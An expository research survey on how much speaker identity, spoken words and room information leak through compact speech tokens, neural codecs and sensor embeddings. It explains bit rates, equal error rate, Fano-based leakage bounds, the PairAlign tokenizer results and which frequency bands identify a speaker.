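# Speaker identity and spoken content in compact speech tokens and sensor features

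## Speech tokens, learned features and how leakage is measured

Speech tokens are symbols from a learned, finite vocabulary, each standing for a short stretch of audio. A tokenizer converts a recording into a sequence of these symbols, and a second program can often turn them back into speech. Related systems skip the vocabulary and reduce each second of sound to a short list of numbers, called a feature vector. Engineers use both to send speech over low-bandwidth connections, to divide work between a device and a server, and to train language models on speech. Both take up a small fraction of the space that the recording needs, but they can still carry the speaker's identity, the words and traces of the room. Because they can't be played directly as audio, they are easy to mistake for anonymous data. Researchers study how much of this information remains, how to remove it, and how to test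 whether the removal worked.

### One second of speech, from waveform to token

Speech is commonly stored as 16,000 samples per second at 16 bits each, or 256,000 bits per second. A neural codec is a pair of networks, an encoder and a decoder, that learn to compress such audio and rebuild the waveform. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon et al., 2025) describes the usual layout, in which the encoder produces a sequence of vectors, a quantizer replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list, and the decoder rebuilds the sound from those entries.

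*Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-Preserving Speech Representation Learning* (2025) presents the Universal Speech Codec, which Tura-Vecino, Maji and colleagues built at Amazon. The codec's encoder shortens the signal by factors of 2, 2, 4, 5 and 8, so that 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, become one vector. A second of speech, originally 16,000 samples, becomes 25 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 19,200 numbers in total. The encoder alone therefore does not reduce the amount of data, but it rearranges the sound so that the quantizer can discard most of the detail.

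The quantizer holds a codebook, a list of K vectors c₁ to c_K, and looks for the entry nearest to the encoder's vector z:

$$q(z)=\arg\min_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}}\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2$$

The index q(z) is the token. Only the index has to be sent, because anyone with the same codebook can use it to look up the vector. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a token as log₂ K bits, rounded up, where K is the number of codebook entries. A token therefore takes 10 bits with a codebook of 1,024 entries and 14 bits with one of 16,384.

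Cluster tokens apply this rule to the output of an existing speech model. Researchers most often use HuBERT and WavLM, which were trained on tens of thousands of hours of unlabelled audio to predict hidden stretches. Both models output 50 vectors a second, called self-supervised features. To get a codebook, a developer runs k-means clustering on a sample of these vectors. The algorithm assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the centres settle. The final centres form the codebook. With 500 centres, each index takes 9 bits and the stream runs at 450 bit/s.

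Developers can use fewer bits by shrinking the codebook or lowering the frame rate. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) lowers the frame rate by joining neighbouring frames into one longer vector before clustering. Some systems also delete immediate repeats of a token, which shortens the sequence but, as Guo and colleagues note, loses information about how long each sound lasted. Cluster tokens come without a decoder, so developers have to train one to turn the tokens back into audio.

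Neural codecs are designed to reconstruct the waveform faithfully, but a single codebook usually leaves too much error. Most therefore use residual vector quantization (RVQ), which quantizes the vector, subtracts the chosen codebook entry, quantizes the remainder with another codebook, and continues through M layers.

$$r_1=z,\qquad q_m=\arg\min_k\lVert r_m-c^{(m)}_k\rVert^2,\qquad r_{m+1}=r_m-c^{(m)}_{q_m},\qquad \hat z=\sum_{m=1}^{M}c^{(m)}_{q_m}$$

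For example, if the vector is (3.2, 1.1) and the nearest entry in the first codebook is (3, 1), the remainder is (0.2, 0.1). If the entry nearest to that remainder in the second codebook is (0.25, 0), the decoder uses the sum of the two entries, (3.25, 1). Using two tokens leaves half the error of using only the first.

The layers therefore run from coarse to fine, and a decoder can work from the first few alone, at a lower bit rate and with poorer sound. Developers have used this order to steer the words into the first layer. According to *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (2026), SpeechTokenizer's first codebook is trained to imitate HuBERT features, and Mimi's to imitate WavLM features. Content tokens are meant to carry the words, and acoustic tokens the sound of the voice. Many papers call content tokens "semantic", although Mousavi and colleagues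 and Guo and colleagues point out that they track phonetics more than meaning. Both names for these tokens describe what the designer intended, and a "content" stream may well contain a good deal of information about the voice.

The bit rate follows from the frame rate F and the codebook sizes:

$$B=F\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lceil\log_2 K_m\rceil$$

The first codebook in the Universal Speech Codec has 16,384 entries, so each token takes 14 bits, and 25 tokens per second make 350 bit/s. Five further layers of 1,024 entries add 50 bits per step, or 1,250 bit/s, for a total of 1.6 kbit/s. The full stream is 160 times smaller than the audio, and the first layer alone is about 730 times smaller. The codecs listed by Guo and colleagues range from 250 bit/s for one version of LSCodec to 24 kbit/s for EnCodec at its highest setting. These rates all assume that every token from a codebook takes the same number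 of bits, and a codec that gives frequent tokens shorter codes can go lower.

Sensors often don't use a codebook. In *From Sound to Occupancy*, Chae and Son (2026) designed a microphone unit that helps detect whether an office is in use. The device measures the energy in 64 frequency bands 100 times a second, which gives 6,400 values per second. A small convolutional network turns these into features, averages them over frequency, takes their mean and maximum over the second, and projects the result to 32 numbers. This pooled embedding is one vector for the whole second and doesn't record the order of events. At the usual 32 bits per number, it takes 1,024 bit/s, roughly the rate of a small codec.

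| Stream | Contents of one second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit audio at 16 kHz | 16,000 samples × 16 bits | 256,000 |
| Cluster tokens, 500 centres | 50 tokens × 9 bits | 450 |
| Universal Speech Codec, first codebook | 25 tokens × 14 bits | 350 |
| Universal Speech Codec, all six codebooks | 25 × (14 + 5 × 10) bits | 1,600 |
| Mimi, eight codebooks of 2,048 entries | 12.5 × 8 × 11 bits | 1,100 |
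| Pooled embedding | 32 numbers × 32 bits | 1,024 |

### Why such streams exist, and who might read them

The oldest motive for compact speech tokens is sending speech in fewer bits. *Large Speech Model Enabled Semantic Communication* (Tian, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends speech over unreliable links as Mimi tokens, at 550 bit/s to 2.06 kbit/s. The system drops tokens where the speech has little content, repeats important ones when the connection is bad, and uses a speech language model to predict whatever is lost in transmission.

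Language models are a newer reason to convert speech to tokens. They predict the next item from a finite list, which tokens provide and a waveform does not. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) names two early examples, AudioLM, which continues a piece of speech by predicting audio tokens, and VALL-E, which reads text aloud in a new speaker's voice by predicting codec tokens. Tura-Vecino and colleagues also trace the privacy problem to this use, since a model trained on people's recordings may produce output that closely resembles them.

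One reason to split the work between a device and a server is privacy, because the raw audio stays in the room. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (Nicolaou and Efstratiou, 2026) draws on a project that put acoustic sensors into three care homes for twelve months. Residents and carers objected most to the system's ability to pick up their conversations. The project therefore switched recording off whenever the system detected speech, but this meant that a radio playing in the background could stop the sensor from recording for much of the day. Sending only features computed from the audio would be a better solution, provided that they don't reveal what was said or who said it.

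The privacy risk from speech tokens and features depends on who holds them. The server's operator has the data by design. Chae and Son assume an outsider who has broken into the server, sees everything the device transmits and knows the encoder. In their hardest case, this attacker also has clean, labelled recordings of the people in question. Nicolaou and Efstratiou assume an attacker who gets the processed sound from storage or a remote service and runs ready-made recognition software on it. Neither study considers an attack on the device itself, where raw audio exists briefly.

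Anyone who receives a speech dataset can try to identify the speakers without breaking into a system. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in their report on the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, describe a game in which a user shares speech so that someone can transcribe it or recognise the emotion in it, and an attacker uses the same speech to find out who is talking. Someone who receives a collection of tokens for training is in the attacker's position, with no time limit. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (2025) lists price gouging, stalking and identity theft among the possible consequences.

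An ignorant attacker applies ordinary speaker recognition to protected data as if it were unaltered. An informed attacker knows the protection method, passes other recordings through it and trains on the results. The VoicePrivacy organisers required every anonymizer entered in their 2024 contest to be tested against an informed attacker.

### Measuring what leaks about the speaker

Speech tokens and features can leak information about the speaker, the words or the surroundings, and each kind of leak needs its own measure. Leakage about the speaker is the best studied, and most attacks use a speaker embedding, a vector that summarises a voice so that recordings of the same person have similar vectors. The attacker computes embeddings for a known and an unknown recording and uses the cosine of the angle between them as a similarity score.

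In closed-set identification, the attacker has a list of candidates and must choose one. Chae and Son took 40 speakers, trained a classifier on 1,319 of their utterances and tested it on another 1,301. A classifier used to test what can be recovered from a representation is called a probe. Its accuracy means little unless compared with chance, which here is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. An accuracy of 20% would be eight times chance in this test, but below the 50% expected by chance with two candidates. For traits such as sex, where one group may be larger, the baseline is the share of the larger group (53.0% in the same study).

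*Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* notes that when the database is large or the method is noisy, the top match will probably be the wrong person. The paper therefore studies where the true speaker ranks among all the candidates. A speaker who ranks third out of a million has lost nearly all anonymity, but top-match accuracy counts this as a failed attack.

Speaker verification needs no list. The attacker asks whether two recordings come from the same person, who may be someone the system never met in training, and answers yes if the similarity score reaches a threshold θ. There are two ways to be wrong: accepting a pair from different people (a false accept) and rejecting a pair from one person (a miss). A strict threshold trades false accepts for misses. The equal error rate (EER) is the error at the threshold where the two rates meet:

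$$\mathrm{EER}=P_{\mathrm{fa}}(\theta_{\mathrm{EER}})=P_{\mathrm{miss}}(\theta_{\mathrm{EER}})$$

Suppose an attacker scores ten pairs. Five are genuine, each from one person, and score 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.41. The other five are mixed, each from two people, and score 0.70, 0.52, 0.37, 0.25 and 0.12. A threshold of 0.80 rejects all the mixed pairs but also three of the genuine ones. A threshold of 0.40 accepts all the genuine pairs but also two mixed ones. At 0.60, the attacker accepts the mixed pair at 0.70 and rejects the genuine pair at 0.41. Both error rates are then one in five, so the EER is 20%.

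A higher equal error rate (EER) means better privacy, up to 50%, where the scores of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs overlap so much that the attacker is guessing. Using the same attack, Nicolaou and Efstratiou measured an EER of 4% on speech in a reverberant room with no other sound, and 49.5% on background noise without speech.

An EER describes the whole group of speakers, so it can hide a minority who are still easy to recognise. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) adds noise to speech data and finds settings at which the attacker's average performance approaches chance. At those settings, the attacker still recognised 20 to 30% of same-speaker pairs, using a threshold strict enough to accept only 1% of different-speaker pairs, and so could act on those matches with some confidence. In *Beyond EER*, Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2026), working with the US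 National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored five de-identification systems on five measures, including how well an attacker can infer personal traits and how similar the embeddings are before and after protection. The measures captured separate kinds of leakage, so a system that looks safe on EER can do badly on other measures.

Identification accuracy and EER cannot be converted into each other. Chae and Son warn that a fall in closed-set accuracy may not carry over to verification, so they do not compare their figures with those in the anonymization literature. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) finds that a person's risk depends on the attacker's recognition model, the anonymizer and the amount of speech available, and that a risk measured under one combination does not transfer to another.

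### Measuring words and surroundings

The standard measure for words is the word error rate (WER), which compares an automatic transcript with what the person really said:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{\text{substitutions}+\text{deletions}+\text{insertions}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

If someone says "the kettle is on the stove" and the recogniser writes "the cattle is on stove", there is one substitution and one deletion in six words, so the WER is 33%. Designers of an anonymizer want a low WER because the words should stay usable, while designers of a room sensor want a high one.

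The WER is a flawed measure of leakage because speech recognisers tend to invent text when they hear something unintelligible. Fifteen invented words against the six real ones would give a WER of 250%, which doesn't show how many words leaked. Chae and Son therefore report the share of words recovered. They find the longest sequence of spoken words that also appears in the transcript in the same order, gaps allowed, and divide its length by the number of words spoken. By this measure, the kettle sentence scores four out of six. Nicolaou and Efstratiou use a similar hit rate and also report a floor for it. On recordings with no speech, the recogniser's invented words still matched a little over 2% of the reference words by chance.

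Both measures need a correct transcript, which a device in someone's home does not have. For that case, *CLEAR* (2026) proposes running several different recognisers on the protected audio and checking whether they agree, on the reasoning that independent programs will rarely produce the same wrong words.

A speech recogniser needs audio as input, so an attacker must first convert tokens or embeddings back into sound. Chae and Son trained a decoder to turn their embeddings into a spectrogram, converted that into a waveform and gave it to Whisper, a widely used recogniser. As they acknowledge, a poor transcript could mean either that the words are gone from the embeddings or that the decoder was not good enough to recover them. An attack can therefore prove that there is a leak, but its failure does not rule one out.

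Surroundings include the room, the microphone, other people and nearby activity. Researchers test for them with a probe, as they do for a closed list of speakers, but what counts as a leak is harder to define. Nicolaou and Efstratiou score how well a classifier recognises cooking, dishwashing or watching television from the processed sound. They want a high score because a care service needs to recognise these activities. Their threat model excludes the daily routine that the same sounds reveal, but if a burglar or an insurer had the processed sound, the same score would also measure the leak.

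## Why a low bit rate does not by itself hide the speaker

A compact speech stream can discard most of a recording and still have room to identify the speaker, because naming a speaker takes very few bits. Each bit can halve a list of equally likely candidates, so picking one person out of N takes log₂ N bits. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same quantity to score anonymizers. Picking one of 40 speakers takes 5.3 bits, one of 462 takes 8.9, and one of the world's eight billion people takes about 33. The first codebook of the Universal Speech Codec, one of the lowest-rate streams described so far, produces 350 bits every second. Three of its 14-bit tokens cover 120 milliseconds of speech and can hold 42 bits, enough to give everyone alive a different label.

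Size alone could hide the speaker only if the whole recording were tiny. A message of B bits has 2^B possible values, so it can separate at most 2^B people. With N equally likely speakers, even a perfect attacker is therefore limited to

$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac{2^{B}}{N}$$

For a limit on bits alone to guarantee that an attacker identifies the right speaker out of 462 less than 10% of the time, the entire recording, however long, must fit into five bits, but a single token from a 512-entry codebook already takes nine.

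A tokenizer with enough bits to encode the speaker's identity could in principle use them all for the words. Its training largely determines what it encodes. *21Codec* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) compares two versions of a codec, both running at 800 bit/s. One was trained to make a speaker classifier fail, using audio with randomly shifted voice resonances. A new classifier, trained on the finished tokens to choose among 41,481 speakers, identified the right one for 7.36% of utterances from the ordinary version and 5.14% from the other. The modified training reduced correct identifications by about 30% at the same bit rate, but left them far above the chance rate of 0.002%.

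### Voices change slowly and words change quickly

A speaker stays the same for a whole utterance, while the speech sounds change many times a second. An attacker can use this difference to separate the two. Suppose, as a simplification, that each feature vector x_t is the sum of a fixed part s, which belongs to the speaker, and a changing part c_t, which is the current sound's deviation from the average sound. The mean over T frames is then

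$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t=s+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t$$

When T frames are averaged, the deviations caused by the spoken words largely cancel because they point in different directions. If the frames are independent, the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The mean therefore retains information about the speaker but little about the words.

Averaging the features of an utterance can identify its speaker, as van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021) found in *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*. They used a model trained by contrastive predictive coding, a self-supervised method in which the model learns to pick the true continuation of a recording from a set of decoys. They averaged the features of five known utterances for each of 40 speakers, then matched the mean of each new utterance to the nearest speaker average.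 The match was right 95.8% of the time, and the equal error rate (EER) was 6.7%. A program trained specifically to recognise speakers reached 98.8% accuracy and an EER of 1.6%.

Token numbers have no meaningful average, but an attacker can count how often each token appears. Suppose that a certain token makes up 10% of Anna's speech and 6% of Ben's. An attacker who checks whether a single token is this one can guess the speaker correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Ten seconds of speech at 50 tokens per second gives 500 tokens, of which about 50 will be that token if Anna is talking and about 30 if Ben is. These counts typically vary by only five to seven either way, so an attacker who answers "Anna" whenever the count reaches 40 will be right about 95% of the time. Neighbouring tokens in real speech are not independent, so the attacker would need more speech, but could also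 count hundreds of other tokens.

Measurements show the same contrast. When van Niekerk and colleagues replaced each feature vector with one of 50 cluster tokens, a linear classifier given a single token identified the right speaker only 3.4% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* instead counts tokens from a 256-entry codebook over 30 seconds of conversation. Using only those counts, without the order of the tokens, it ranks the true speaker first among 11,696 people in 10.8% of cases. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) finds that HuBERT token counts also retain information about the speaker. Averaging within each second may likewise help explain why Chae and Son could recover almost no words from their office sensor but could still identify the speakers.

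*Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank* also measures such leaks in bits. On average, the token counts revealed 2.45 of the 13.5 bits needed to identify one of the 11,696 speakers, and a count of pitch values revealed 0.99 bits. Information from independent features adds up, so an attacker with both can narrow down the speaker further than with either one.

Evidence also adds up over utterances if the attacker knows that they come from the same person. For utterances y₁ to yₙ that are independent once the speaker X is fixed, the attacker adds a score for each one:

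$$\log P(X\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)=\log P(X)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i\mid X)+\text{constant}$$

A slight preference for the right speaker in each utterance can thus add up to a confident identification. But in an experiment on pitch, *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* finds that the leak grows with longer samples only at first, then levels off and even shrinks slightly. The paper suggests that a person's speech drifts over time, so a long sample matches the reference recording less well. The leak grew far more slowly than in the theoretical worst cases, where it rises in proportion to the length of the recording or to its square root.

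### PairAlign, a tokenizer with a third as many tokens

If identity needs so few bits, a shorter token stream could still leak all of it. Banerjee and Arora (2026), in *PairAlign*, measured how much simple attacks recover from such a stream. Most tokenizers produce tokens at a fixed rate. PairAlign writes its tokens one at a time, as a language model writes text, and stops when it produces an end marker. An encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors Z, and a decoder assigns a probability to each possible string of tokens τ₁ to τ_L:

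$$p(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_L\mid Z)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}p(\tau_l\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{l-1},Z)$$

Each choice depends on the sound and on the tokens already written, so the length of the string is also something the model learns.

Banerjee and Arora trained the system in three stages. They began with an ordinary tokenizer, also used as their baseline, that has 512 codebook entries and deletes immediate repeats. Next, they froze it and taught the decoder to reproduce its token strings, both from the original clip and from a copy with changes such as added noise, reverberation or short gaps. In the last stage, a slowly updated copy of the whole model supplied new target strings, which could become shorter than the old ones. The training also penalised the model for assigning high probability to strings that belonged to other clips, because otherwise it could match the two versions of a clip by giving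 every clip the same string.

On TIMIT, a collection of short read sentences, PairAlign produced 8.28 tokens per second, compared with 28.21 for the baseline. A three-second clip became about 25 tokens instead of 85. At nine bits per token, the bit rate fell from 254 to 75 bit/s.

Nothing in this training requires the model to discard information about the voice. The original clip and its altered copy have the same speaker, and a token that reflects the voice can help distinguish a clip from other people's. The decoder also receives the mean of the encoder's vectors at every step. Van Niekerk and colleagues identified speakers from a mean of this kind.

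For the speaker probes, Banerjee and Arora used 4,620 three-second clips, ten from each of 462 speakers. They counted the single tokens, pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams) and runs of three (trigrams) in each clip. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to identify the speaker from these counts and tested it on held-out clips. For verification, they compared the counts by cosine similarity, using all 20,790 same-speaker pairs of clips and an equal number of different-speaker pairs.

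| Counts given to the attacker | Speaker named, baseline | Speaker named, PairAlign | EER, baseline | EER, PairAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 20.2% | 12.4% | 21.2% | 27.7% |
| Bigrams | 18.1% | 6.8% | 25.1% | 43.8% |
| Trigrams | 13.1% | 3.6% | 33.1% | 47.2% |
| Guessing | 0.22% | 0.22% | 50% | 50% |

The shorter stream leaked less in all six comparisons, even though Banerjee and Arora had not trained it for privacy. This is evidence that coarser tokens can make a speaker harder to recognise, at least for an attacker with simple tools and three seconds of speech. But the best attack on PairAlign still reached 12.4%, which is 57 times the chance rate.

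Part of the improvement may come from the attacker having fewer tokens to count. PairAlign needs about ten seconds of speech to produce as many tokens as the baseline does in three, so longer recordings could partly reverse the improvement. The coarser tokens also lost detail about the speech sounds. A classifier given one token identified the phone (an individual speech sound) 24.3% of the time with PairAlign and 28.9% with the baseline.

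Banerjee and Arora also measured how closely individual tokens are associated with speakers, using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. The score was slightly lower for PairAlign (0.233) than for the baseline (0.249). But when they took into account the phone, or speech sound, being spoken, PairAlign scored slightly higher (0.362 versus 0.351). An attacker who already knows which sound the speaker is making would therefore learn slightly more about the voice from a PairAlign token than from a baseline token.

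Banerjee and Arora say the reduced leakage is "not a privacy guarantee". They suggest it may be a side effect of coarse tokens, and warn that a stronger attacker, or one that examines longer runs of tokens, may recover more.

A lower token rate does not necessarily mean less information. In a separate experiment, Banerjee and Arora shortened the baseline's output with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces a common pair of tokens with one new token. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, this cut the rate from 30.69 to 14.51 tokens per second. Anyone with the list of replacements can restore the original string exactly, so the shortened version keeps all the information about the speaker that the original contained. The vocabulary grew from 512 tokens to more than 120,000, so each token took 17 bits instead of nine, and the bit rate fell only from about 276 to 247 bit/s.

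### Turning an attacker's accuracy into bits

An accuracy of 12.4% among 462 speakers does not directly tell us how many of the 8.9 bits have leaked. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, provides a minimum. *An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility* (2020) gives it in this form, written here with logarithms to base 2:

$$H(X\mid Y)\le h(P_e)+P_e\log_2(N-1)$$

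Here X is the speaker, Y is the token string and P_e is the attacker's error rate. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the speaker that remains after seeing the tokens. The term h(P_e) is the uncertainty about whether the attacker's guess is right:

$$h(P_e)=-P_e\log_2 P_e-(1-P_e)\log_2(1-P_e)$$

The reasoning rests on how many bits it would take to correct the attacker's guess. Telling the attacker whether the guess was right takes h(P_e) bits on average. If it was wrong, which happens in a fraction P_e of cases, identifying the speaker among the other N − 1 people takes at most log₂(N − 1) more bits. The attacker's remaining uncertainty cannot exceed the average total of these bits.

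Before seeing any tokens, the attacker faces log₂ N bits of uncertainty. The leaked information I(X;Y) is the amount by which the tokens reduce it:

$$I(X;Y)=\log_2 N-H(X\mid Y)\ge\log_2 N-h(P_e)-P_e\log_2(N-1)$$

With single-token counts, the attacker's error rate was 79.85% on the baseline and 87.60% on PairAlign. The minimum leaks per three-second clip are therefore:

$$\text{Baseline: } 8.85-0.72-7.07=1.06\text{ bits}$$

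$$\text{PairAlign: } 8.85-0.54-7.75=0.56\text{ bits}$$

The calculation assumes that all speakers are equally likely, which holds here because each one contributed ten clips. Applying it to 21Codec would be risky because 44 of the 41,481 speakers supplied 30% of that codec's training examples, and they may have been just as common in the test.

A clip can reveal at most the full 8.85 bits, and PairAlign's string of about 224 bits has ample room for them. PairAlign therefore leaks between 0.56 and 8.85 bits, and the baseline leaks between 1.06 and 8.85. Because these ranges overlap, the figures alone show that the attacker found less in PairAlign's string, but not that PairAlign leaks less.

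If 0.56 bits were the most that PairAlign could leak, no attacker could name more than 12.4% of these speakers from one clip. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) uses Fano's inequality this way, to derive a limit on every attacker's success from a limit on the leaked information. But a designer has to prove the limit on leaked information from the way the system works, because testing attacks cannot establish it.

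### Why a failed attack says little about a stronger one

A successful attack proves that the tokens leak information about the speaker, because no computation on them can add such information. A failed attack does not rule out a leak, and the same is true of attempts to recover words. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (2024), which studies leaks from the updates that computers exchange while training a shared model, notes that a defence can defeat an attack without necessarily reducing the information leaked.

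In the PairAlign results, the attacker's accuracy fell from 12.4% with single-token counts to 3.6% with trigram counts, and the minimum leak from Fano's inequality fell from 0.56 to 0.10 bits. Yet trigram counts include almost all the information in single-token counts, since summing them by first token gives the count of every token except the last two in the clip. The trigrams were probably too rare to learn from, because 512 symbols allow 134 million possible trigrams, while a clip contains about 23 and the classifier had only about eight training clips per speaker. Testing only trigrams would have given an EER of 47.2%, close to guessing, for tokens that give 27.7% when counted singly.

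The type of classifier can matter even more. Since the mean of the features reveals the speaker, van Niekerk and colleagues subtracted each utterance's mean and rescaled the features to the same variance. The accuracy of a linear classifier that identified speakers from single frames then fell from 93.4% to 14.8%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 89.0%. This may be because a voice does more than shift every sound by the same amount. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* models a speaker as a matrix that transforms every content vector, and subtracting a mean would not undo such a transformation.

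An attacker may also do better by turning the tokens back into sound first. In *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens* (2026), a standard speaker-recognition network had an EER of 2.21% on the original recordings, 3.38% when trained directly on EnCodec tokens, and 2.57% on audio features rebuilt from EnCodec's compressed version. The decoder works from the tokens alone, so the tokens must contain at least as much information about the speaker as the rebuilt sound. Most of the increase in EER on tokens therefore came from the network making poorer use of the speaker information in them, rather than from the codec removing it.

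Which of two attackers identifies speakers better can depend on the system under attack. Chandra and colleagues compared a standard speaker-recognition model with one trained to rely on cues such as rhythm and accent. The standard model ranked the true speaker first slightly more often on unprotected speech. After anonymization, the model trained on rhythm and accent cues ranked the true speaker first more often for six of the seven systems tested.

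## Speaker information in cluster tokens and codec tokens

Cluster tokens and codec tokens both keep information about the voice, but for different reasons. K-means places its centres as close as possible to the feature vectors, without distinguishing differences between sounds from differences between speakers. When there are few centres, giving each speech sound its own centre reduces the distances most, because different sounds lie far apart. Adding many more centres also divides single sounds into variants, some of which belong to particular voices.

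Suppose each feature is a single number. The vowel "ee" gives 0 when Anna says it and 2 when Ben does, and "ah" gives 10 for Anna and 12 for Ben. Two cluster centres will settle at 1 and 11, leaving a squared error of 1 per frame, whereas separating Anna from Ben would put the centres at 5 and 7 and leave an error of 25. The token therefore reveals the vowel but not the speaker. Four centres will settle at 0, 2, 10 and 12, with no error, and each token then reveals both vowel and speaker.

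Larger codebooks divide real speech sounds more finely. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference*, trained speech recognisers on WavLM cluster tokens and examined the vectors that the recognisers learned for them. The average squared distance between a phone's token vectors and their mean rose from 1.21 with 128 centres to 1.59 with 4,096. Some of this variety comes from neighbouring sounds rather than from the voice. Wagner, Thallinger and colleagues (2026), in *Content is What Remains*, compared people reading the same sentence. With 200 centres and immediate repeats deleted, converting one reader's token string into another's required changing about 23% of it for HuBERT and 21% for WavLM. Part of this difference comes from the readers' different accents.

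A neural codec keeps the voice because it has to rebuild the recording. Suppose that Anna's recording x_A and Ben's recording x_B of the same sentence produced identical tokens. The decoder would return the same output y for both, and by the triangle inequality

$$\lVert x_A-y\rVert+\lVert x_B-y\rVert\ge\lVert x_A-x_B\rVert$$

If the encoder gave recordings of two different voices the same tokens, the decoder would produce the same output for both, and at least one output would be wrong by at least half the difference between the recordings. Training penalises this error, which pushes the encoder to give the two voices different tokens. Each additional codebook allows a smaller error and therefore a closer copy of the voice.

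### The early belief that clustering removes the speaker

Several early papers on cluster tokens claimed that clustering separates the words from the voice, or that the speaker's identity is lost unless the system adds it back. They relied on resynthesis, in which a synthesiser turned the tokens back into speech, a speech recogniser checked the words, and a speaker-recognition model checked the voice. Yeh and Tang (2024), in *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, objected that a synthesiser can add details that aren't in the tokens, so its output doesn't reliably show what the tokens contain.

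They instead tested the tokens directly by training a speaker-verification network on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews. They gave it HuBERT's features, the k-means centres that replace them, or the remainder after subtracting the centre from the feature. If clustering separated words from voice, the centres would contain the words and the remainder the voice. They also trained a second network to identify phones, using recordings of newspaper text read aloud.

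| Input, from HuBERT's ninth layer | Speaker EER | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| K-means centres, 1,024 entries | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Remainder | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| RVQ with eight codebooks | 12.8% | 14.8% |

Clustering removed much of the speaker information, but the EER of 21.5% was still well below the 50% expected from guessing. It also made phones harder to recognise by a similar factor, and the remainder kept both speaker and phone information nearly intact. Quantizing the remainder with seven more codebooks restored much of the speaker information. On the fourth layer, eight codebooks gave an EER of 9.9%, which fell to 5.9% after Yeh and Tang adjusted the codebooks to reproduce the spectrogram more closely.

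Onda and colleagues still describe cluster tokens as speaker-invariant. They trained a synthesiser on one woman's recordings, gave it tokens from other speakers, and measured how closely the output resembled her voice. The similarity was 0.80 to 0.82 for tokens and 0.73 for the original features, so tokens carry less of the source voice than features do, which agrees with Yeh and Tang. But a high score in this test doesn't show that the tokens contain no speaker information. Even the original features, which clearly identify the speaker, scored 0.73, probably because the synthesiser had learned only one voice.

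### Which parts of the sound identify a speaker

A speaker's voice is hard to remove partly because it shares the same parts of the sound as the words. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* locates speaker information by altering recordings and checking whether two speaker recognition models, ECAPA-TDNN and one built on WavLM, still work. Its main score is the average similarity of same-speaker pairs minus that of different-speaker pairs.

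A Fourier transform describes a short stretch of sound as a set of frequencies, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position in its cycle (its phase). In one experiment, the researchers kept the magnitudes and randomised the phases. The score was then 82% of its original value with the WavLM model and 77% with ECAPA-TDNN. When they kept only the phases, the score fell to 0.7% with ECAPA-TDNN and below zero with WavLM, so neither model could recognise the speakers.

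In another experiment, the researchers used a program called WORLD to separate pitch from the spectral envelope, the broad shape that the throat and mouth give to the spectrum. They then combined one person's envelope with another's pitch. With ECAPA-TDNN, a recording that kept the speaker's envelope retained 79% of its similarity to that speaker, and one that kept only the pitch retained 26%. With WavLM, the figures were 92% and 82%. The gap is smaller partly because these are shares of the raw similarity, which can be high even between different speakers and averaged 0.64 between them in the study's test of emotional speech.

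The envelope also distinguishes one vowel from another, so a tokenizer that discarded it would lose much of the speech. Discarding pitch would lose less, at least in languages where pitch doesn't distinguish words.

The researchers trained classifiers on separate frequency bands to find which reveal the most about a speaker's identity. Among 100 English speakers, the classifiers identified the correct speaker 92.1% of the time from the 1–4 kHz band, 89.3% from 4–8 kHz, and 50.1% from 20–24 kHz. Among 98 Mandarin speakers, accuracy was 82.5% from 1–4 kHz, 72.4% from 4–8 kHz, and 42.8% from 16–20 kHz, the highest band for that group. Chance is about 1% for both groups. Classifiers given only duration and loudness scored around 6%.

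People could not use the high frequencies in the same way. In the study, 45 listeners rated how similar two voices sounded, from 1 to 5. Unaltered recordings of the same speaker averaged 4.44, and those of different speakers averaged 2.29. Removing everything above 8 kHz made no difference (4.45), and removing everything above 4 kHz lowered the same-speaker rating to 3.81. The 1–4 kHz band alone scored 2.92. Same-speaker pairs scored 1.24 with only sound above 8 kHz and 1.07 with only 12–20 kHz, both below the rating for different speakers at full bandwidth. Such narrow bands sound unnatural, which may have depressed the ratings. But a classifier can recognise a speaker from sound in which people hear no resemblance, so a listening test is not enough to show that a representation is anonymous.

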